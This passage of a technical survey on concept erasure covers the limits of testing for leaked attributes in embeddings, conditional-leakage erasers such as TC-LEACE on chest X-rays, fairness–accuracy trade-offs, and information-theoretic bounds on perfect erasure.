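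Small leaks are also hard to measure. Song and Ermon tested several mutual information estimators on images, checking whether the estimate was zero for independent variables, did not rise after further processing and doubled for two independent copies of a pair. No estimator passed every test. Those that model the densities themselves did poorly when mutual information was low, which is the range that matters after erasure. Most of the others correctly returned zero for independent variables, but an estimate near zero doesn't rule out a leak, just as a failed attack doesn't. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) avoids optimising mutual information directly because it is hard to estimate, and instead assumes that representations take finitely many values.

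### When the data have fewer dimensions

Embeddings with 768 coordinates may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, in which case these rates overstate how much data is needed. The Gaussian kernel depends only on distances between points. If all the vectors lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace, their distances are the same as in ten dimensions, and so are HSIC and the power of its test. The density rate also improves to n^(−1/7), so halving the error takes 128 times the data instead of 2³⁸⁶. For a smooth curved surface, similar rates are possible with the surface's own dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, in place of 768.

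If real embeddings lie near a low-dimensional surface, there is good reason to expect kernel tests to do better on them than on 768 independent coordinates. This is not guaranteed, because the leak also has to vary smoothly along the surface. A random table can place all its codes on a single line, where the intrinsic dimension is one, and its labels are still impossible to learn. If gender affects only small deviations from the surface, an analysis that keeps only the main directions will miss the leak, while an attacker who uses all 768 coordinates may find it. Data alone also cannot establish that the dimension is low, since some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points.

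### Why a non-significant test doesn't show erasure

An independence test assumes that nothing leaks and rejects that hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely under it. With γ = 27.7, the test of the leak in variance fails to reject about six times in seven, although an attacker can be right 66% of the time. A smaller sample makes failure to reject even more likely, so someone who treated a non-significant result as proof of erasure could pass almost any eraser by collecting too little data.

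A test of erasure has to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that leakage is at least some level ε, and it is rejected only if an upper confidence bound on leakage falls below ε. FARE's certificate has this form. The random table rules out a useful bound of this kind on leakage to arbitrary attackers when R is unrestricted.

For MMD, and hence for HSIC, such a bound does exist and holds for any distribution. With 5,000 people per group and a Gaussian kernel, a standard concentration inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true MMD exceeds its estimate by at most 0.055. On fully erased data at γ = 27.7, the estimate would be about 0.016, so we could certify that MMD is below roughly 0.07. But MMD is only 0.022 for the shifted mean and 0.002 for the larger variance, so both leaks would pass as well.

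A limit on MMD restricts attackers only in proportion to how smooth they are. If an attacker's score h(R) has norm B in the kernel's function space, then

|E[h(R) | woman] − E[h(R) | man]| ≤ B·MMD

A certified MMD of 0.07 therefore guarantees a difference of at most 0.07·B for any score with norm at most B. *Obliviator*, which uses HSIC as a training loss, explicitly assumes that any dependence between representation and concept has a smooth structure. It needs this assumption because, without a limit on the norm, complex functions could show apparent dependence in samples of independent variables. In the example with the larger variance, a score needs a norm of about 50 to separate the group averages by 0.1. For a random table with 10¹² codes, MMD is typically about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a score that gives every woman 1 and every man −1 needs a norm of about a million.

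## Erasing a concept within each task class

Full independence is hard to verify and may also be the wrong goal. Most nurses are women, so anyone allowed to learn a person's occupation can already guess gender better than chance. If R is supposed to reveal occupation, erasing that association makes R less useful for predicting occupation and hides only what occupation already reveals. A better requirement is that R add no information about gender beyond what occupation provides. R should then have the same distribution for women and men with the same occupation Y, which makes R independent of gender C given Y.

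He and colleagues call the guess from Y alone "imputation" and whatever R adds to it "conditional leakage". Without conditional leakage, I(R;C) is at most I(Y;C), and any occupation classifier that uses only R is right equally often for women and men within each occupation. LEACE doesn't ensure this, as the remaining gap on the biographies showed.

### Neither condition implies the other

Suppose gender and occupation (surgeon or nurse) are independent coin tosses. Let R be 1 for female surgeons and male nurses, and 0 for everyone else. Half the women and half the men have R = 1, so R is independent of gender. But an attacker who also knows the occupation can determine the gender exactly from R.

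For the reverse case, suppose there are as many women as men, 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons, the rest are nurses, and R is the occupation. Within each occupation, R is constant, so it gives no information about gender. Across the whole population, guessing "man" for surgeons and "woman" for nurses is right 80% of the time.

When two binary variables C and Y are associated, as in this second case, no useful R can meet both conditions. Let h₁ and h₀ be the probabilities that R falls in some set for surgeons and for nurses, and let π_c be the share of surgeons in group c. If R is independent of C given Y, then

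P(R in the set | C=c) = h₀ + π_c·(h₁ − h₀)

Full independence requires this to be equal for women and men. Since π_c differs between them, h₁ must equal h₀. The same holds for every set, so R carries no information about occupation.

An R that is fully independent of gender but still helps to predict occupation must therefore leak gender within occupations. For example, R could be 1 for all female surgeons, three eighths of female nurses, five eighths of male surgeons and no male nurses. Half of each gender then has R = 1, but a surgeon with R = 0 must be a man.

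### A test with no power

How hard it is for an auditor to check for conditional leakage depends on Y. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) consider a continuous Y, such as a salary. They prove that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every distribution with a density under which R and C are independent given Y, then the test also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution with a density under which they are dependent given Y. At α = 5%, such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem also covers a binary C.

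*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a test can wrongly report a leak. Let Y be a normal variable and D its thirtieth decimal digit. Set R = D + noise and C = D + noise, where the two noise terms are independent standard normals and C is a number here, such as an age. R and C have a correlation of 0.89, which Y's leading digits do not explain. But Y determines D, so R and C are independent given Y and there is no leak.

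The proof constructs such a case for any test. Suppose a test rejects some dependent distribution with probability above α. Shah and Peters round C to finitely many binary digits and place them far along in Y's binary expansion. This barely changes Y, but Y now determines the rounded C, so R gives no further information about it. A little noise gives all the variables a density while keeping the hidden digits readable. If the test rejects on a finite union of boxes in the space of possible datasets, a small enough shift hardly changes its rejection probability. The test then still rejects with probability above α even though independence given Y now holds, so it does not limit its false-alarm rate to α. Other rejection regions can be approximated by boxes, and at least one of the many ways of hiding the digits avoids the places where the approximation fails.

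One might suspect that every dependent distribution simply has a conditionally independent one right beside it. Shah and Peters show otherwise: for bounded variables, some dependent distributions are at least 1/24 away in total variation distance from every conditionally independent one. What comes arbitrarily close is a mixture of many conditionally independent distributions. A shorter proof by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, makes this visible. Draw a population of M people from the dependent distribution, and then draw n people from that population with replacement. No two members share a value of Y, so within the population Y identifies the person and fixes both R and C. Independence given Y holds trivially, and a valid test rejects with probability at most α. The sample differs from n fresh draws only if someone appears twice,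 so

P(reject | dependent) ≤ α + n(n − 1)/(2M)

M can be as large as we like. This argument counts repeats in the same way as the random-table argument, but its conclusion is worse for the auditor, because without conditioning a permutation test can at least find many leaks.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

The biographies have 28 occupations, and there the problem disappears. An auditor can run a permutation test that shuffles gender labels only among people with the same occupation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the false-alarm rate at α for any distribution. Its power comes from people who share a value of Y. If every value occurs only once, there is nothing to shuffle and the test never rejects. The same thing happens in practice when Y is discrete but very detailed, such as the full text of a document. (Certifying that no leak exists remains impossible in general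 even with two classes, because a random table can hide gender within each of them.)

Valid tests with power also exist if the distribution of C given Y is known, for instance because an experimenter assigned C at random. Otherwise the auditor must assume something about how R and C vary with Y.

Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption about two regressions. It predicts R from Y and C from Y, multiplies the two residuals for each person, and divides the average product by its standard error. If R and C are independent given Y, the result is approximately standard normal, provided that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. The test can miss a leak if, for example, R is higher for women at low salaries and higher for men at high salaries, because the products can then average to zero.

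Kernel tests can detect such patterns because they compare residuals of kernel features and weight them by a further kernel on Y. They are also known to raise too many false alarms. He, Pogodin and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain this, and attribute it to errors in the regressions. If both R and C rise with Y and both regressions underestimate the rise, both residuals still rise with Y and so correlate with each other, even if nothing leaks. If the exact conditional averages are known, a simple test is valid at every sample size and detects any fixed leak given enough data. But this test is very cautious. With Gaussian kernels, 10,000 people and α = 5%, it rejects only if the statistic exceeds 0.55, whereas the right threshold is of order 1/n. Choosing a kernel on Y that makes the test sensitive to real leaks also tends to make it more sensitive to regression errors.

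### Weaker guarantees and smoothness

Most practical tests have only a pointwise guarantee, which is weaker than the theorem requires. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to α or below, but how much data this takes depends on the distribution. The t-test for a zero mean has only this kind of guarantee among distributions with finite variance, yet it eventually detects every nonzero mean. Two earlier papers claimed similar tests for conditional independence, but their proofs were wrong.

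Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, settles the question. For any sequence of tests with a pointwise guarantee and any ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution for which the limiting power is at most α + ε, even among distributions with smooth densities. So no such test eventually detects every leak. But pointwise tests aren't useless in the way uniform ones are. Sutherland constructs one whose power tends to

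α + (1 − α)·min(1, Δ/δ)

where Δ measures the conditional dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and the user chooses δ. At α = 5%, a leak half the size of δ triggers a rejection 52.5% of the time, and a leak of size δ or more almost always does. Letting δ shrink as the sample grows would catch every leak, but then some conditionally independent distribution has a false-alarm rate that keeps returning to nearly 100%.

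A different way out is to assume that people with similar values of Y have similar distributions of R and C. The auditor can then sort people into narrow bins by Y and shuffle within bins. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, bound the false-alarm rate when the auditor chooses the bins after seeing the values of Y. If the distributions of R and C each change by at most L·|y − y′| in total variation between two values of Y, and no bin is wider than h, the rate is at most

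α + 4nL²h²

With 10,000 people, Y between 0 and 1 and L = 1, a thousand equal bins add at most 4 percentage points. A hundred bins would make the bound larger than 1. The factor h² appears because each bin contributes the change in R's distribution times the change in C's, so it is enough for either distribution to be nearly constant. For test statistics that sum a contribution from each bin, Chen and colleagues prove a second bound that usually allows wider bins.

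The thirtieth-digit example violates the assumption, since neighbouring values of Y have unrelated thirtieth digits. Chen and colleagues show that, for any distribution with conditional densities, the relevant differences between neighbours vanish as data accumulate, but possibly arbitrarily slowly. Neighbours are also farther apart when there are several conditioning variables. If Y spreads evenly over d dimensions, they are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the bound above guarantees nothing once d reaches 2.

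### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines what global erasure leaves behind when Y is binary, so these testing problems don't arise. In its example, a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The dataset, CANDID-PTX, has 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

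The covariance between R and C splits into a part within the two diagnosis classes and a part between them:

Cov(R, C) = (1 − q)·Cov(R, C | Y=0) + q·Cov(R, C | Y=1) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of images with pneumothorax, ρ_y is the share of images in class y with tubes, and μ_y is the mean of R in class y. LEACE sets the left side to zero. If the diagnosis still shifts the mean of R, the last term isn't zero, so some covariance within the classes must remain to cancel it.

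He and colleagues instead set the two within-class covariances to zero and leave the last term alone. Their eraser, TC-LEACE, uses the LEACE formula with these two covariances as the columns of U, so it removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires both tube and diagnosis labels, but new images don't need labels.

The table gives results for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. All numbers are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. The attackers within diagnosis classes also receive the diagnosis as input. The first two rows use either logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

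| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube within diagnosis classes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still predict a tube within diagnosis classes with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor who looked only at the overall AUROCs would conclude that the embeddings add nothing, because the attacker's 0.804 is below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. The auditor would also judge that TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE, although the two are almost equal within classes.

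LEACE makes linear classifiers much worse at detecting pneumothorax because it has to equalise the average scores of images with and without tubes. Suppose pneumothorax raises a linear score by d, with or without a tube. Pneumothorax is 77 percentage points more common in images with tubes, so their average score would be 0.77d higher. LEACE therefore has to lower their scores by 0.77d relative to images without tubes that have the same diagnosis. A pneumothorax treated with a tube then scores only 0.23d above an image with neither pneumothorax nor a tube. In the experiment, a linear classifier ranked treated cases above images with neither 95% of the time before LEACE and 61% after. For untreated cases, the figure fell only from 89% to 81%.

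Sampling error doesn't explain all of the remaining linear leak. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released embeddings themselves, logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two classes after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Another method, which subtracts the average difference between images with and without tubes, raised a neural network's score within classes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited embeddings. Most of that average difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it pushes apart images with the same diagnosis.

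The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image models. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage within classes, measured by how far the AUROC exceeded 0.5. TC-LEACE did no better at stopping nonlinear attackers, whose scores were only 0.004 to 0.009 lower. Its advantage for linear classifiers appeared mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest association, and over all 85 pairs it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

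## Groups with different base rates and the accuracy that must be lost

If an eraser works within each occupation, R can still reveal the occupation itself. But if R must be fully independent of gender, and women and men hold an occupation at different rates, R cannot allow perfect predictions of that occupation, however much information X contains. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a lower bound on the number of errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

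Let π_c = P(Y=1 | C=c) be the base rate of group c, such as the share of surgeons among its members. Let e_c be the share of group c for whom a predictor Ŷ = h(R) is wrong. If R is independent of C, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

To prove this, start with a single group. The share that Ŷ labels "surgeon" differs from the true share only because of mistakes, so the difference is at most the error rate:

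|P(Ŷ=1 | C=c) − π_c| ≤ e_c

Since Ŷ depends only on R, it is also independent of C, and it labels the same share p of both groups "surgeon". The triangle inequality then gives

|π₁ − π₀| ≤ |π₁ − p| + |p − π₀| ≤ e₁ + e₀

Suppose there are as many women as men, 70% of men and 30% of women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. The error rates for men and women must add up to at least 40%. The overall error is their average, so it is at least 20%, even if X determines occupation exactly.

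Some predictors reach this limit. For example, Ŷ could label as "surgeon" all female surgeons, two sevenths of female nurses, five sevenths of male surgeons and no male nurses. Half of each gender then gets the label "surgeon", so setting R = Ŷ makes R independent of gender, and 20% of each gender gets the wrong label. Zhao and Gordon consider only the case where Y and C coincide when they show that their bound is tight, but the same construction works for any two base rates.

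Any p between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same total. At p = 0.7, every man gets the right label and 40% of women get the wrong one. If 10% of the people were women, the overall error would be only 4%. This is why Zhao and Gordon add the two groups' error rates instead of averaging over people.

The optimal predictor treats women and men differently, so a label-free eraser can produce it only if gender can be inferred from X. If X contained only the occupation, R would be independent of gender given occupation. As the previous section showed, R would then have to be useless for predicting occupation, and the overall error would be 50% instead of 20%.

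Zhao and Gordon present their theorem as the first quantitative result on this trade-off. In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer disagreed and pointed to earlier work by Menon and Williamson.

### What a small leak buys

If R is only approximately independent of C, Ŷ may label different shares p₁ and p₀ of the two groups "surgeon". The triangle inequality then has one more term:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₁ − π₀| − |p₁ − p₀| ≥ |π₁ − π₀| − TV

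Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of R in the two groups. A small leak can considerably reduce the lower bound on error. If R is a label that is "surgeon" for 56% of men and 44% of women, it reveals only about 0.01 bits about gender, but the overall error can fall from 20% to 14%.

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on data from the 1994 US census, where Y is whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In their data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 0.197. The last column of the table is this difference minus the measured gap in predictions.

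| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap in positive predictions | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Zhao and Gordon correctly call these results consistent with the theory, but the theorem explains little of the pattern. The errors already added up to more than 0.197 without an adversary, because the census features don't determine income. Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the gap and increased the sum by only 0.020. The gap barely changed when the weight was raised to 50, but the sum increased by another 0.065. Predicting a low income for everyone would give a sum of 0.423, so the network with the largest weight had lost more than half of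 its advantage over that guess.

They also prove that the two error rates must be close if R has similar distributions in both groups, the labels contain little noise and the best prediction rules for the two groups nearly agree. In this experiment, the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 at the largest weight.

### The limit in bits

The chain rule for mutual information gives a similar limit without reference to any particular predictor. If I(R;C) = 0, then

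I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;Y,C) = I(R;C) + I(R;Y|C) = I(R;Y|C) ≤ H(Y|C) = H(Y) − I(Y;C)

With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and equal groups, H(Y) is 1 bit and I(Y;C) is about 0.12 bits, so R can carry at most 0.88 bits about occupation. (With X in place of Y, the same steps show that I(R;X) is at most H(X|C).)

No R reaches 0.88 bits in this example. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive the exact maximum for binary Y and C, assuming that X determines both and that the eraser may use randomness:

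max I(R;Y) = H(Y) − |π₁ − π₀|·H(C)

Here this is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits. An eraser with three codes achieves it:

| Code | Men with this code | Women with this code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% of men, all surgeons | 30% of women, all surgeons |
| 2 | 30% of men, all nurses | 30% of women, all nurses |
| 3 | 40% of men, all surgeons | 40% of women, all nurses |

Each code is equally common among women and men, so R is independent of gender. Codes 1 and 2 determine the occupation. Code 3 leaves one bit of uncertainty about it, and 40% of people have that code, so 0.4 bits of uncertainty remain on average.

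No eraser can do better. For each code, surgeons make up some share of the men with that code and some share of the women. Entropy is concave, so the remaining uncertainty is lowest when every share is 0 or 1. A code then leaves no uncertainty if its two shares agree and one bit if they differ. Over all codes, the men's shares must average 0.7 and the women's 0.3, so the two shares must differ for at least 40% of people.

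The missing 0.28 bits are the conditional leakage of the previous section. When R is independent of C,

I(R;Y) = I(R;Y|C) − I(R;C|Y)

In the example, someone who knows a person's gender can work out the occupation from the code, so I(R;Y|C) reaches the full 0.88 bits. But someone who knows the occupation learns 0.28 bits about gender from the code, since a surgeon with code 3 must be a man.

Zhao and colleagues also consider an encoder that preserves everything about Y. Such an encoder must leak at least I(Y;C), which is 0.12 bits here, and R = Y leaks exactly that much. Choosing at random between this encoder and the three-code eraser, and recording the choice in R, gives every compromise on the straight line between them. An even mixture keeps 0.8 bits about occupation and leaks 0.06 bits about gender, so it is better than a trained encoder that leaks the same amount but keeps only 0.7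 bits about occupation. Estimating these quantities from data is easy only if R takes few values.

Suppose Y and C are numerical and have correlation ρ, such as salary (Y) and age (C). If the average of C is the same for every R, then R can provably explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in Y. The same limit applies when R and C are fully independent, since independence implies this condition. With ρ = 0.5, R can explain at most 75% of the variance in salary. If R is allowed to explain up to 5% of the variance in age, the limit rises to 91%. These limits are attainable when Y and C are linear functions of jointly Gaussian features.

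### More than two occupations

With several occupations, the share of a group that Ŷ places in any set of occupations differs from the true share by at most e_c. The total variation distance between predicted and true occupations in the group is therefore also at most e_c. The triangle inequality gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ · Σ_y |P(Y=y | C=1) − P(Y=y | C=0)|

The right side is the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions. Suppose 50% of women are nurses, 30% teachers and 20% surgeons, compared with 10%, 30% and 60% of men. The floor is then ½·(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. The floor is never smaller than the difference between the groups' shares in any set of occupations, so comparing only the shares of nurses shows that it is at least 0.4.

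With more than two groups, the floor is the minimum sum of distances from the groups' label distributions to one common distribution. The minimum has no general formula, but *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2022), the journal version of Zhao and Gordon's paper, shows how to compute it by linear programming.

Computing the floor for *Bias in Bios* requires the number of women and men in each of the 28 occupations, because overall totals for gender and occupation don't determine it. Published accuracies give only a rough upper limit. On BERT embeddings, Simai and colleagues report about 74% accuracy at predicting occupation, while a gender classifier scored about 56%, roughly chance. If their R were fully independent of gender, the unavoidable overall error could be at most 26%. Two versions of Obliviator reached only 56% and 61% occupation accuracy at similar gender accuracy.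 On the same assumption, different base rates could account for at most 26 points of their error rates of 44% and 39%.

### Protection against later uses of R

Someone who publishes a representation R can't control which decisions other people base on it. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a credit bureau that cleans data before passing them to a bank. If the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of R is TV, then for any decision based on R alone, the groups' rates of positive outcomes differ by at most TV. This holds whatever the decision-maker's intent, and even for tasks nobody has thought of yet, provided that the applicants come from the same population for which TV was calculated.

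An honest bank pays for this protection too. The same three researchers call the extra loss the cost of mistrust in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019). It compares the best decision from R with the best decision from X, where both aim for the same compromise between accuracy and equal outcomes. The cost is zero if the best decision is the same for all the people whom the eraser merges into one code. The 2017 paper also bounds the cost when the probabilities of Y=1 and C=1 vary smoothly with X. If they change by at most l_Y and l_C per unit of distance, and λ is the weight on equal outcomes, the cost is at most

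(l_Y + λ·l_C) · E‖X − f(X)‖

A small edit therefore loses little accuracy, but full independence may require a large edit. In experiments on census and criminal-justice data, McNamara and colleagues made their eraser increasingly strict, and prediction errors rose only slightly. They attribute this to features that predict Y but aren't related to C.

A guarantee for one population may fail for another. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that for every representation R that isn't constant, there is a population where a decision based on R completely reveals group membership. Since R isn't constant, some man and some woman have different codes. If a population contains only men with his code and women with hers, a decision based on the code reveals each person's group.

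Real populations rarely change that much, but ordinary changes also cause leaks. At a hospital where half of the women and half of the men are surgeons, the two-valued eraser from the start of this section still changes the labels of two sevenths of male surgeons and two sevenths of female nurses. It therefore labels 36% of men and 64% of women "surgeon", so an attacker can guess gender correctly 64% of the time. An attacker who saw the true occupations would learn nothing about gender, so the eraser causes the entire leak.

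This is consistent with *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), which introduced FRG and claims guarantees for all later models and tasks. Those guarantees concern the distribution that supplied the data. Lechner and colleagues agree that a designer who knows the distribution on which people will use R can achieve equal rates of positive decisions.

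The weaker goal of independence within task classes also fails for several tasks at once. Lechner and colleagues consider two binary tasks, Y₁ and Y₂, on the same population. If R allows perfect predictions of both, a decision-maker assigned to the first task can output Y₂ instead. For that to reveal nothing about gender beyond Y₁, Y₂ must be independent of gender given Y₁. By the same reasoning, Y₁ must be independent of gender given Y₂. The two conditions fix the ratios between the four combinations of labels, so each combination must be equally common among women and men. Hence both tasks must have equal base rates in the two groups. (The published theorem overlooks one exception: if Y₂ is always the opposite of Y₁, both conditions hold whatever the base rates are.)

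Lechner and colleagues show that two representations can each be perfectly fair and yet allow complete discrimination when combined. This happens, for example, when C is the product of two random signs and each representation contains a different one.

Evaluations that use a single task can miss leaks of this kind. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained existing methods with one label and used their representations to predict others. On a dataset of health records, the gap between groups was sometimes larger than with an unfair baseline when the predicted label was only weakly related to the training label. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers guarantees for unknown tasks under several fairness criteria, but these are only approximate when the criteria conflict.

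### When the floor is misleading

If Y and C are independent, the floor is zero, but erasure can still destroy all the useful information. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are surgeons, and X is a single yes/no feature:

| | Share with the feature | Surgeons among those with it | Surgeons among those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 75% | two thirds | none |
| Men | 25% | all | one third |

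Guessing "surgeon" for everyone with the feature is right 75% of the time. But X has only two values, and their frequencies differ by gender, so any R computed from X that is independent of gender must also be independent of X. Accuracy then falls to 50%. Zhao and Gordon's theorem allows perfect accuracy here because it does not depend on what X contains.

The theorem also measures accuracy against recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose Y records whom a hospital promoted: 70% of men and 30% of women. Half of each group deserved promotion, but the hospital also promoted undeserving men who made up 20% of all men, and passed over deserving women who made up 20% of all women. A predictor that identifies exactly the deserving people loses 20 points of accuracy by the recorded labels, because it disagrees with them for 20% of each group. Its error rates for the two groups add up to 0.4,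 the minimum the theorem allows.

An ordinary test set can't show this, because its labels have the same bias. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls an eraser effective if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything relevant to the task. The paper proves that no eraser can be both when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the recorded promotions did reflect merit, the same R would misjudge one person in five, and we couldn't tell the two cases apart from X, C and the recorded Y.

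## Perfect erasure over a finite set of representations

A company that publishes embeddings often doesn't know what others will use them for, so it can't design an eraser around a task label Y. It can instead try to keep as much of X as possible. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ask how many bits of X can survive when R is fully independent of C. Their answer holds against every attacker, under these assumptions:

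- X, R and C each take finitely many values.
- The designer knows how likely each value of X is within each group.
- No value of X occurs in more than one group, so X determines C.
- X has more possible values than there are groups.

The paper's example is a table of word embeddings, since English has finitely many words. The eraser takes only X as input, but under the third assumption it can look up the group. The random table from the section on hidden labels also meets these conditions if the designer has the whole table. The designer can then exactly remove the leak that auditors couldn't detect from a sample.

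### The most that can survive

Because the eraser computes R from X alone and I(R;C) is zero, the chain rule from the previous section gives

I(R;X) = I(R;C) + I(R;X|C) = I(R;X|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|R,C) ≤ H(X|C)

R reaches the bound exactly when R and C together determine X.

Because X determines C, H(X|C) equals H(X) − H(C). Perfect erasure must therefore remove at least as many bits as the concept contains. For 15,000 equally likely words, split evenly between two gender groups, X has 13.87 bits, and at most 12.87 can remain after erasure.

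The four corners used earlier show how an eraser can reach the bound. Two women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), two men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally likely. X has 2 bits and gender has 1, so at most 1 bit can remain after erasure. An eraser that keeps only the first coordinate outputs 1 and −1 equally often for women and men, so R reveals nothing about gender. Anyone who knows both R and the gender can work out the original point, so R keeps the full 1 bit that the bound allows.

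### Trading leakage for utility

The bound comes from research on privacy. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, study the smallest leak I(R;C) that any label-free eraser can achieve while keeping at least t bits of X. They call this smallest leak, as a function of t, the privacy funnel. If G(t) stands for it, then

max(0, t − H(X|C)) ≤ G(t) ≤ t·I(X;C)/H(X)

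The lower limit follows from the chain rule above without assuming that I(R;C) is zero. Publishing X with probability t/H(X) and a blank symbol otherwise reaches the upper limit. This keeps t bits on average and leaks a fraction t/H(X) of I(X;C).

In the example with four corners, an eraser that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits. Publishing X three quarters of the time keeps 1.5 bits but leaks 0.75. A better eraser tosses a coin to decide whether to publish the whole point or only its first coordinate, and records which it chose. It also keeps 1.5 bits but leaks only 0.5. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who rename the function the erasure funnel, at one point give the upper limit as the smallest possible leak, but this eraser leaks less.

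If C determines X, for example because C is a person's identity, any information R contains about X is also information about C. Perfectly erasing C from R therefore leaves no information about X.

Earlier work also showed that, for finite X and C, an R independent of C can keep information about X exactly when each value x can be given a weight w(x), not all zero, so that the weights average to zero within every group. An eraser can then output 1 with probability ½ + εw(x) and 0 otherwise, for a small ε. R equals 1 with probability ½ in every group, but it still depends on X. Such weights always exist when X has more values than there are groups, because there are then more unknown weights than equations. The amount of information R keeps may be tiny.

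*Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) states the condition as linear dependence among the vectors of group probabilities P(C|X=x). It shows that if X and C are both binary and dependent, perfectly erasing C also erases all information about X, as happened with the yes/no feature in the previous section.

### Groups with the same probabilities in a different order

Suppose each group has four vectors, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for women and 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for men. The second list is a permutation of the first, so an eraser can assign one code to the two vectors that have probability 0.1, another to the two that have probability 0.2, and so on. Women and men then have the same distribution over codes. Anyone who knows the group can reverse the map, so R keeps all 1.85 bits of H(X|C).

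Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call such a map a perfect erasure function, or PEF. It works for any number of groups whose probabilities are permutations of one another. If all vectors in a group are equally likely and the groups have the same size, any one-to-one pairing works.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also argues that the bound can't be reached without this condition, and the paper's slides state it as "if and only if". The argument is correct for deterministic erasers. Reaching the bound requires R and C to determine X, so a deterministic eraser can't map two vectors from the same group to the same code. Each group's codes therefore have the same list of probabilities as its vectors, and independence requires these lists to match across groups. The argument doesn't apply to randomized erasers, because they can split one vector's probability among several codes.

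### Groups with different probabilities

Suppose women and men are equally common. Women have vectors a and b, each with probability ½. Men have vectors c and d, with probabilities ¾ and ¼. The bound is the average of the two groups' entropies, 1 bit for women and 0.81 bits for men, or about 0.91 bits. A deterministic eraser can give both groups the same distribution only by mapping everyone to a single code, so it keeps no information.

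PEF therefore becomes random when the groups' probabilities differ. It chooses a common target distribution for the codes and decides how often each vector should go to each code. With two equally likely codes as the target, women's vectors can go to one code each. For men, the best assignment is:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector c | 50% of men | 25% of men |
| Vector d | none | 25% of men |

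A joint distribution like this, with fixed row and column totals, is called a coupling. The information that R keeps about men's vectors is the row entropy plus the column entropy minus the joint entropy of the table, or 0.81 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits. Since the totals are fixed, the best coupling is the one with the lowest joint entropy, called the minimum-entropy coupling. R keeps 0.66 bits on average over women and men. If the target were the men's probabilities, ¾ and ¼, it would keep only 0.56 bits.

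Finding a minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is NP-hard even with two equally likely codes. The joint entropy is at least the entropy of the group's own distribution, and the two are equal only if each vector maps to a single code. The vectors must then split into two sets with equal total probability. Deciding whether a list of numbers allows such a split is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

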